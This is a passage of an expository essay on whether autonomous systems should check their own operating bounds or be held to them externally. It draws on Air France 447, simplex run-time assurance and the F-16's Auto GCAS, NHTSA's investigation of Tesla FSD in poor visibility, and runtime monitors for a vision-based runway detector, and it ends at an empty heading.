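# Self-assessment versus external enforcement of an autonomous system's operating bounds

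## Two ways to keep an autonomous system within its bounds

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that decides for itself how to achieve the goals people give it. Driverless trains, drones, robotaxis and software agents that write code and send email all fit this description to some degree. Designers can prepare such a system for only some conditions, so its safety depends on something detecting when it has left those conditions and responding sensibly. In self-assessment, the system does this itself, using its own sensors and reasoning. External enforcement relies on people and equipment outside the system to hold it to a limit by means that do not depend on its judgement. Most real systems use both. The choice between them is older than machine learning, and some of the most thoroughly documented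 cases come from aviation.

### The stall warning of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and it loses much of its lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down.

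France's civil aviation safety investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. According to their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the trouble began when ice crystals, in all likelihood, blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a reduced mode without the A330's usual protection against stalling. The aircraft still had a stall warning, a synthetic voice that called "STALL, STALL" whenever the highest valid angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, as the aircraft climbed and slowed, the warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds.

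The aircraft had not recovered. Its angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and it was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning stopped because the computers are designed to treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the airspeed measurements on all three channels fall below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without a valid reading. This rule is sensible because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to measure anything and could otherwise set off spurious warnings. But in a stall this extreme, the steep angle itself pulled the measured speed below the cut-off. When the copilot at the controls pushed the nose down, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have reacted to the warning by pulling up, which silenced it.

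The evidence does not support blaming the crash on the silence. Neither copilot had mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds when it sounded continuously, and the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to regain control by the time the warning became intermittent. But it found that the stopping and starting may have made it considerably harder for the captain, who had just returned to the cockpit, to work out what was happening. The investigators recommended that the European regulator require a review of how the warning functions at very low measured speeds. Still, the design was a poor one for an alarm, because it worked near the limit but failed far beyond it, where the correct response switched it back on.

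### Bounds, and the four jobs of keeping them

A bound is a limit on where, when or how a system may operate, such as an area, a speed, a visibility level or a list of network addresses that a program may contact. The stall warning's threshold marks one such limit. For a whole vehicle, engineers collect the bounds into an operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from the car industry and from a standard by the engineering body SAE, which lists weather, geography, time of day and road features among the possible conditions. Leahy and colleagues want it extended to other autonomous systems, such as household robots, where the conditions vary in different ways.

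Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, turns the idea into simple logic, and the exercise shows where self-assessment is exposed. Describe the surroundings by a set of attributes, each with a range of possible values: road type, presence of pedestrians, speed and so on. Every possible combination of values belongs to the operational domain, meaning the world as the vehicle might find it. An ODD specification is then a list of conditions joined by "and". Shakeri's example is a system that may drive only if

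road type = motorway, and pedestrians present = false, and speed < 60 km/h.

The ODD is the set of all combinations of values that make every condition on the list true. Monitoring the ODD means checking whether the current values meet all of these conditions.

But in Shakeri's definition the current values are those that the vehicle's own sensors measure. A car whose camera has missed a pedestrian will find the second condition satisfied. The car may not measure some attributes at all, as with Shakeri's example of a vehicle that has no smoke detector. Designers can also leave an attribute out of the specification. Under what he calls the permissive assumption, any value of an omitted attribute is allowed, so a specification that does not mention road type allows every type of road. In all three cases a vehicle can pass its own check while it is outside its competence, and better sensors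 help only with the first two.

A monitor watches a system and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. The fallback is a simpler, safer behaviour, such as braking, landing or ending the task, that takes over once the system reaches a bound. The two need separate design work. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should, but cannot by itself determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from now on, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions.

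Keeping a system within a bound can be split into four jobs: *setting* the bound, *measuring* whether the system is inside it, *acting* when it is not, and *reporting* what happened. Each job can be done inside or outside the system. On flight 447, the designers had set the threshold, the aircraft measured, the pilots had to act, and the flight recorders recorded what happened, though search teams did not recover them until 23 months later. The pilots are outside the system if it means only the flight computers, but inside it if it means the whole aircraft, as it would to an air traffic controller.

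An external check such as air traffic control can depend on data from the system it is checking. The crew, or the aircraft's automatic link, tried three times to connect with the control centre in Dakar through a system in which the aircraft regularly transmits its own position and altitude. Two attempts failed because Dakar's computer held no flight plan for the flight, and one because the registration in the plan was incomplete. The BEA later simulated a working connection. It would have produced a message about a change of altitude at 2:10 and, at 2:17, a warning that the aircraft was not keeping to its assigned altitude. The warning would have come two and a half minutes after the aircraft hit the water. Both messages would also have relied on the aircraft's own measurements. The blocked probes alone lowered the altitude indicated on two of the three channels by at least 300 feet, and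 a change of 200 feet was enough to trigger a message, so the first message might have reflected the ice as much as the climb.

Self-assessment and external enforcement therefore differ in degree. A geofence is a geographic boundary that equipment stops a vehicle from crossing. If the vehicle finds its position with the same satellite receiver it navigates by, only the setting of the bound is external. In a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach, the acting is external too, but people may still rely on the program's own account of what it did inside. One has to ask who does each of the four jobs, and with whose data.

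### Run-time assurance

Engineers have a standard design, called run-time assurance, for keeping a system within bounds when they cannot fully trust the part that steers it. Its best-known form is the simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces run-time assurance with an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

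The design has four parts besides the vehicle. A *main controller* does the steering. It may be a human pilot, a neural network or any other complex controller, and it need not be proved safe. A *monitor* tracks the vehicle's state and detects when it is about to breach a safety limit. A *backup controller* does one thing, such as roll level and pull up, and is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A *switch*, or decision logic, passes on the main controller's commands until the monitor detects danger, then passes on the backup's. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the arrangement for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system was running. They later applied it to learned components.

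The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. A car driving towards a wall violates no constraint until it touches the wall, and by then braking is useless. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states in which no constraint has yet been violated, from the safe set, the states from which the backup can still prevent a violation. A car with speed *v* and braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so at distance *d* from the wall it is in the safe set only when *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second and the wall is 40 metres away, the highest safe speed is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. At 25 metres per second the car needs 62.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even though it is still in the constraint set.

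The monitor must therefore track how close the system is to the edge of the safe set and keep some margin. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) states the general rule that the main controller may run as long as the backup is guaranteed to recover the system. If engineers estimate the safe set too cautiously, the arrangement becomes less useful because the backup keeps taking over from a main controller that was operating safely. For complicated vehicles, it may be impossible to compute the set in advance, and the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation. Auto GCAS does this by projecting its recovery path and comparing it with a terrain profile, plus a buffer.

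The design is attractive because the safety case rests on the simple parts, so it does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it each time they change that controller. This suits learned controllers, whose behaviour nobody can check exhaustively beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing before deployment always leaves a gap, because open environments, shifts in the data and uncertain perception produce behaviour that no one anticipated, and it proposes the simplex architecture to close that gap during operation. Other work extends the pattern beyond collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a check on whether a command would still let a vehicle avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. *Semantic Quorum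 Assurance* (2026) describes a check that changes proposed by AI agents to cloud infrastructure must pass before they take effect, though its assurance that a change is sound is only probabilistic.

However, the guarantee holds for a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues say it lapses when the real vehicle departs significantly from that model. It also assumes that the monitor knows the vehicle's true state. In their diagram of the architecture, the same measured state feeds both the main controller and the safety mechanism. Simplex separates the monitor from the controller, which protects against a controller that computes a bad command from good data but not, by itself, against bad data that reaches both.

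False alarms are a concern for Auto GCAS, as they are for the A330's stall warning. Auto GCAS's designers made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering with the pilot their second, and preventing collisions their third. A needless pull-up can be dangerous in itself, and a fault in the inertial navigation could in principle make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore set it to intervene very late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and the engineers concluded that a recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

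For the same reasons, the requirements bar Auto GCAS from acting when the angle of attack is too high, when the aircraft is too slow, during landing and refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The first two conditions are very close to those in which the A330's stall warning stopped. One seemingly important difference is that Auto GCAS must tell the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre. On flight 447, the stall warning could be silent either because the angle of attack was acceptable or because the computers had rejected the readings.

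### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one condition disables two protections meant to back each other up. The A330's airspeed measurement is an example. The aircraft has three Pitot probes, and its flight computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and average the remaining pair. This works well when a single probe is faulty. But ice crystals in a cloud can block all three probes within seconds of one another, and then the computers no longer have a majority of correct readings with which to reject the faulty ones.

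The ice also affected the stall warning. Losing the speeds took away the computers' protection against stalling, and the warning was meant to be the backup for that protection. But the warning's threshold depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, which the aircraft also derives from the Pitot probes. The BEA found that the warning should have sounded for longer than it did in the first seconds after the autopilot disconnected. With all three probes probably iced, the threshold had jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the aircraft's angle of attack at the time, which silenced the warning for a few seconds.

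Adding more copies of a component does little against failures of this kind. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) observes that replication remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, and that learned components are prone to both. It recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which share fewer failure modes. After the accident, the European regulator allowed at most one probe per aircraft of the type that had been due to replace the lost aircraft's probes. Air France fitted probes from another maker, Goodrich, in two of the three positions and, some months later, in the third. The new probes may well resist ice better, but all three again come from one maker.

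A worked example shows how much common causes can matter. All its figures are illustrative and come from no real fleet.

Suppose that a vehicle leaves its bounds on 1 trip in 1,000, and that its self-monitor catches 99% of these exits in tests. It misses 1%, so 1 trip in 100,000 has an undetected exit. Now suppose that 20% of real exits come from a condition that also blinds the monitor. Dense fog would do, if fog is outside the vehicle's bounds and the monitor relies on a camera. In that condition the monitor catches only 30% of exits and misses 70%. The share it misses overall is

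0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.008 + 0.14 = 0.148,

or 14.8%. Multiplied by 1 in 1,000, this gives an undetected exit on about 1 trip in 6,800, almost fifteen times as many as the tests suggested. Nothing was wrong with the tests as such. They contained too little fog.

Suppose the vehicle also has an external check that misses 5% of exits in all conditions. That is five times the self-monitor's miss rate on paper. Used alone, the external check would let through 1 undetected exit in 20,000 trips, about a third of the self-monitor's rate in the field. If the two fail independently, the share of exits that both miss is 0.148 × 0.05, or 0.74%.

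| Arrangement | Share of exits missed | Trips with an undetected exit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitor, going by its tests | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Self-monitor, when 20% of exits also blind it | 14.8% | about 1 in 6,800 |
| Outside check alone | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Both together, failing independently | 0.74% | about 1 in 135,000 |

Nearly 95% of the exits that the self-monitor misses come from the blinding condition, so improving the monitor in other conditions would barely help. If engineers raised its detection in ordinary conditions from 99% to 99.9%, the rate of missed exits would fall from 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 7,100.

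The example assumes that the fallback works whenever an exit is detected, and it ignores the harm from false alarms. It also assumes that somebody knows how often the blinding condition occurs, which is usually unknown for a new system operating in new places. Most importantly, it assumes that the outside check fails independently of the self-monitor. Suppose instead that the outside check also does worse in fog, missing 25% of the exits there and none elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is still 5%, but the two checks now fail together more often. The combined figure worsens from 1 in 135,000 to about 1 in 29,000, even if their misses within the fog are unrelated. In the worst case, the self-monitor misses every exit that the outside check misses, and the pair does no better than the outside check alone, at 1 in 20,000. Moving a check outside the system makes it independent only if its sensors,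 data and assumptions also differ from the self-monitor's.

### The case for self-assessment

Self-assessment is still necessary, most simply because the system is the only thing present everywhere it operates. Flight 447 left radar coverage at 1:49, about twenty minutes before it met the ice, after which controllers tracked it by its flight plan and by what the crew told them over an unreliable radio link. No outside instrument could have measured its angle of attack. The stall warning was badly designed for the extreme case, but the realistic alternative was a better warning on board, which the investigators asked for.

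The F-16 over Arizona did have an outside monitor. The student's instructor was watching the dive from his own aircraft, with his own eyes and instruments. He ordered the student to recover at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000. His assessment was independent and correct, but he could not move the other aircraft's controls, while the system on board could.

Many bounds also have no outside sensor. A map can show which roads a robotaxi may use, but it may not show that one of them flooded an hour ago. Worn brakes or a failing sensor may show up first, or only, in the vehicle's own behaviour. Leahy and colleagues argue that when a system works in surroundings that differ from those in which engineers verified it, or changes its behaviour by learning, the system itself should determine how far the original verification still holds and tell its users if it has become less reliable.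 It would need some knowledge of its own verification and the ability to reason about it. They also consider systems that run new tests on themselves, but acknowledge that somebody would then have to verify the part of the system that runs those tests.

Less ambitious designs face that difficulty too. A film of dirt on a car's camera lens, or a low sun shining into it, can take the car out of its design domain. No one can measure either from a distance, and the car's best evidence of the problem is often the degraded image itself.

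## Tesla's system for detecting impaired cameras

Tesla faces this difficulty with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. FSD perceives the road through cameras alone. Tesla's earlier cars also used radar, but the company began phasing it out in mid-2021 and introduced "degradation detection" software during the change. This software is meant to detect when glare, fog or airborne dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver in time to respond. Of the four jobs, the car handles measuring and leaves acting to the driver.

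The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since October 2024 whether this arrangement works.

### The federal investigation

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes. In each, according to the notice, a Tesla with FSD engaged had driven into sun glare, fog or dust. One crash injured someone. In another, CBS News reported, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

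On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or presses for a recall. Its notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. The agency had also redefined the alleged defect, which in 2024 was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The case is now more about the car's self-assessment than about how well it drives in fog.

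In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These are an investigator's concerns and not yet a finding of a defect. The nine crashes cannot show how often the warning fails, because a drive on which it came in time would leave no crash report. Nobody outside Tesla can estimate a failure rate without figures such as the monthly mileage driven with FSD and counts of the detector's correct, false and missed detections. NHTSA requested these figures in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July.

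The count of nine may also be too low, because crash reporting, like measurement, depends on Tesla's own data. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. It is also examining six more recent incidents.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak claim even for those three, since an earlier warning can still come too late, and the update would apparently not have affected the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received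 it.

Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a separate improvement to the cameras, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. A companion notice that closed the first stage of the case, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), cites the call. Photon-counting may well help with glare, where plenty of light reaches the sensor and the problem is how the software interprets it. But fog and dust scatter much of the light from a car ahead before it reaches the camera.

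Tesla's fuller answers are not public. They were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the crash data, photon counting and driver alerts. The public file shows no recall or closure since then. Some answers may never appear in it. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response in the same file, on a different subject.

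### Evidence from an impaired camera

An impaired camera's images contain some evidence of the impairment. Low sun saturates part of the image, and dirt on the lens stays in place while the scene moves. Software can look for such signs, and NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla's does so with learned classifiers. The agency asks about the training data for two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including how many examples contain fog, glare or dust, and about the confidence value at which the car issues an alert.

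The conditions that are harder to detect remove information from the image without leaving an obvious mark. In fog, a grey car can fade into the background until software searching the image for vehicles finds none, just as it would on an empty road. This is a common-cause failure, because the warning relies on the same images as the driving it is supposed to back up. The crashes in which FSD missed the vehicle ahead and gave a late warning or none fit this explanation, though NHTSA has not established the cause.

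The agency asked Tesla to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. Tesla cannot identify them from the car's own alerts, because records of drives in those conditions would look the same as records of drives in clear conditions. It would have to find them in other ways, such as through tests in fog of known density, a second sensor, or crashes.

Timing makes the task harder still. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the driver needs 2.5 seconds to respond to an alert, and the brakes then slow the car at 6 m/s². The car covers 75 metres before the braking starts and, by the formula *v*²/(2*a*), another 75 metres before it stops. The alert must therefore come at least 150 metres, or five seconds, before a stationary obstacle. If fog has cut the cameras' range to 60 metres, an alert that waits for the obstacle to appear comes two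 seconds before impact, so the system has to issue the alert when it detects the fog. At that range, the driver could stop in time only from about 57 km/h or less.

Tesla could set the detector to warn on slighter evidence, but then it would give more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. If the detector flags 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would produce about one correct alert and ten false ones in 1,000 minutes, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Auto GCAS can avoid most false alarms by waiting until the last moment because it flies the recovery itself, but a system that hands over to a person has to act sooner.

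NHTSA is also asking about this trade-off, including what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A driver who is looking away will hear a chime but will not see a yellow message, though Tesla may have had good evidence that the old alert annoyed people without helping them.

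### Radar and weather limits

The most direct remedy is to add a second kind of sensor, such as radar. Radar works in low sun, and radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does. It could detect the car ahead when the cameras cannot, and a disagreement between the two would be a sign that the cameras were impaired.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that adding radar makes the system less safe. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. The argument has some merit, because the software has to choose between sensors when they disagree, and a radar that reports nonexistent obstacles will make a car brake needlessly. But Musk also conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone,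 though he said no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radars are now everywhere. Musk's objection is also weaker against a radar that only checks the cameras, since its mistakes would cause needless warnings rather than needless stops.

How the software combines the sensors matters as much as having them. The 2015 Tesla Model S had both a camera and radar, but if it could not classify an object as a vehicle, its emergency braking would respond only if both sensors detected the object, so blinding either one would disable emergency braking for such objects. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes alone would remove this weakness but bring back the false stops.

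According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, a recall might get the radar switched back on in older Teslas, but cars built since Tesla dropped radar have none to switch on. Fitting it to those cars would cost money. Jalopnik expects them to get another software update instead, which would still rely on the cameras to detect their own impairment.

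NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title, since the contents are not public.

A weather limit could work without the cameras. Glare is the easiest condition to predict, because the date, the time and the car's position and heading determine where the sun is relative to the car, though not whether a hill or cloud blocks it. Weather services report fog, but over areas much larger than a fog bank on one stretch of road, and no forecast includes the dust behind a lorry. A limit cautious enough to cover such cases would turn FSD off on many clear roads. This would be less disruptive for a Tesla, whose driver can take over, than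 for a robotaxi company, which would have to suspend its service. The commercial cost to Tesla may matter more. NHTSA has asked Tesla to justify public statements including the company's claim that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk was responding to a post with a video that described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

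### The driver as judge of the bounds

The remaining option is the driver, on whom Tesla currently relies. A driver adds nothing to the price of the car and can see without its cameras, although a low sun can dazzle both. People have disputed for ten years whether drivers can do this job.

On 7 May 2016 a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, hit a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph, and its driver died. According to Teslarati, Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a bright sky. Teslarati also reported that NHTSA was asking how the system determined whether its camera input was "compromised or degraded" and how it told the driver. NHTSA closed that investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

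The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, was more critical. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, and the owner's manual told drivers to use it on highways and limited-access roads. But the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere, as the Williston driver had done, even though the car could identify the type of road from GPS and map data. In its 2017 report, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so.

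Tesla said in a statement that Autopilot significantly increases safety (Fortune, 2017). It had already changed the software so that the type of road affected how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Two years later, Tesla had still not responded to the recommendation, while the NTSB had rated the other carmakers' progress acceptable (Fortune, 2019). Tesla's position, when it gave one, was that a driver-assistance system needs no enforced limits of this kind because the driver judges where it is suitable.

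This is at least consistent with the SAE's classification of Autopilot and FSD as Level 2 systems, which means that the driver must monitor the road throughout. The NTSB answered that people are bad at this sort of passive watching. During the 37 minutes that the Williston driver used Autopilot on his last trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans" to develop the verification method, and the NTSB (2021) complained about this in a letter to the agency. When Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023, it accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

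The recommendation is easier to apply to roads than to visibility, because a car can look up a road on a map but has to detect fog as it drives. To restrict itself to clear air, a car with only cameras would have to use the degradation detection that NHTSA is now investigating.

Leaving the decision to the driver does not avoid that dependence either. A driver can see that it is foggy, but not how much of the road the cameras still pick up. Haze that a driver can see through may hide the car ahead from FSD, and the driver would learn this only from the alert. Tesla's public statements have not made the driver's role clearer. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company how its manuals' instruction to remain attentive at all times fitted with an announcement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". In the July 2026 letter, her office wrote that the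 drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

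## Runtime monitors for a vision-based aircraft landing system

Tesla has not published its camera monitor's detection or false-alarm rates, but aviation researchers have published such figures for a comparable component. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They measured how many of the network's errors the monitors caught and how many of its correct results the monitors rejected.

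### The landing task and its two sets of bounds

A vision-based landing system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) points out that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and that an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

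Dario and colleagues' network has the simpler task of drawing a box around the runway. Its declared operational design domain (ODD) requires clear daylight without fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside an approach cone. The cone covers distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, descent paths of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and deviations of up to 4 degrees to either side. The ODD also limits roll, pitch and yaw.

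Those bounds apply to the whole system. The network also has unwritten bounds, which depend on the images it learned from and may differ from the declared ones. When the researchers checked a dataset of 12,212 synthetic training images against the cone, only 64% were inside it, and they discarded the rest before training. Even so, an aircraft can be at a permitted height in permitted weather and photograph a runway whose surroundings look like nothing in the training set. The network can also work well outside the declared limits. In the study, it was right on about 78% of the test images from outside the cone and 80% of those from inside. A limit on altitude or weather may therefore be sensible for the aircraft but a poor guide to where the network is reliable.

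### Three monitors and their results

The three monitors inspect different things:

- The *position monitor* checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone, using data from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. The study classes this as ODD monitoring. Fog cannot blind this monitor, but it cannot detect fog either, because the dataset has no weather records for it to check.
- The *image monitor* measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and quantity of edges before the network runs. It rejects the image if any of these is at the extreme end of the range in the training data. This is out-of-distribution monitoring, which looks for inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained.
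- The *feature monitor* looks at numbers from the network's last layer before the output. During training, the researchers recorded the ranges of these numbers for correct detections, and the monitor rejects a detection that falls outside them. They call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, because it looks for signs that the model is wrong, whether or not the input is familiar.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. The network made an error on 20% of them. The study reports its results as shares of all images. Converted into rates, they are:

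| Monitor | Network's errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 20% | 19% |
| Feature | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns. The position and image monitors did barely better than that, and only the feature monitor clearly picked out errors. Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because their gains nearly add up when combined, but this is weak evidence because random rejections would add up in much the same way. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. Some of the position monitor's rejections of good results are intended, because it is designed to reject approaches from outside the cone even when the network would have performed well.

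In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the same images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. In the heaviest fog, the image monitor caught 96% of the network's errors, but it also rejected 94% of its correct results. This in effect stopped the system from operating in fog, which is acceptable if fog is outside the declared bounds anyway. But with a medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught only 16% of errors while rejecting 22% of correct results.

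The feature monitor's results with random noise are the most troubling, because it caught a smaller share of the network's errors as the network made more of them. As the noise increased, the network's error rate rose from 20% on the clean images to 32%, 60% and 82%. The share of those errors that the monitor caught fell from 20% to 12%, and then to about 6% at the two higher noise levels. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the network's internals, so whatever disturbs the network disturbs the monitor too. The monitor may also have had nothing to inspect when the network detected no runway. Either way, this is a common-cause failure, because the noise impaired both the network and its monitor.

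Valentin and colleagues built a more elaborate monitor of this kind in response to guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, which calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. They broke their network's internal features down into 512 components, some of which respond to recognisable things such as runway edges and threshold markings. A simple classifier then checks for 34 of these components. It would rank a random image with the runway above a random image without it 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But detecting that the runway is missing is much easier than detecting that haze has shifted an estimate by three pixels.

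### How a model scores its own familiarity with an input

Most research on out-of-distribution detection concerns classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes. Take one that knows only cars and trucks. For each image it computes a raw score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(truck) = e^*z*(truck) / (e^*z*(truck) + e^*z*(car)).

The simplest measure of familiarity is the highest class probability. For example, raw scores of 6 for truck and 1 for car give a 99.3% probability of a truck. If the highest probability is low, the detector treats the image as unfamiliar.

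The probabilities must add up to 100% over the known classes, so none is left for "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog that happens to share the features the classifier uses to tell trucks from cars. The classifier may label the dog a truck with near certainty, yet give a low probability to a photograph of a car beside a truck, although both vehicles are familiar. The probability measures how hard it is to choose between the known classes, not whether the image belongs to any of them. Li and colleagues tested this probability and closely related scores on 14 models. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

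A second approach measures distance. Just before its final step, the network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features, which can be treated as a point in space. The training images of each class form a cluster with a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the cluster's spread in each direction. A common score for an image with features *f* is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster:

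(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*).

Dividing by the spread in this way makes a deviation count for more in a direction in which the training images hardly vary.

This fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish the new image. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, it represented the dogs much like the cats, and the distance score separated familiar from unfamiliar images at 0.537, hardly better than chance. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports more generally that distance scores easily detect inputs very different from the training data but misclassify unfamiliar inputs that resemble it as familiar.

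Finally, the detector needs a threshold. Engineers usually choose one that accepts 95% of familiar images, because they have only familiar images in quantity. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% but leaves the miss rate unknown. If unfamiliar images receive the same scores as familiar ones, no threshold can separate them. Li and colleagues found that several scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures.

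A runway detector has similar weaknesses. It learns which features distinguish a runway from its surroundings in the training images, and a straight stretch of motorway might have enough of them for the detector to mark it as a runway with high confidence.

### Attempts at a better score

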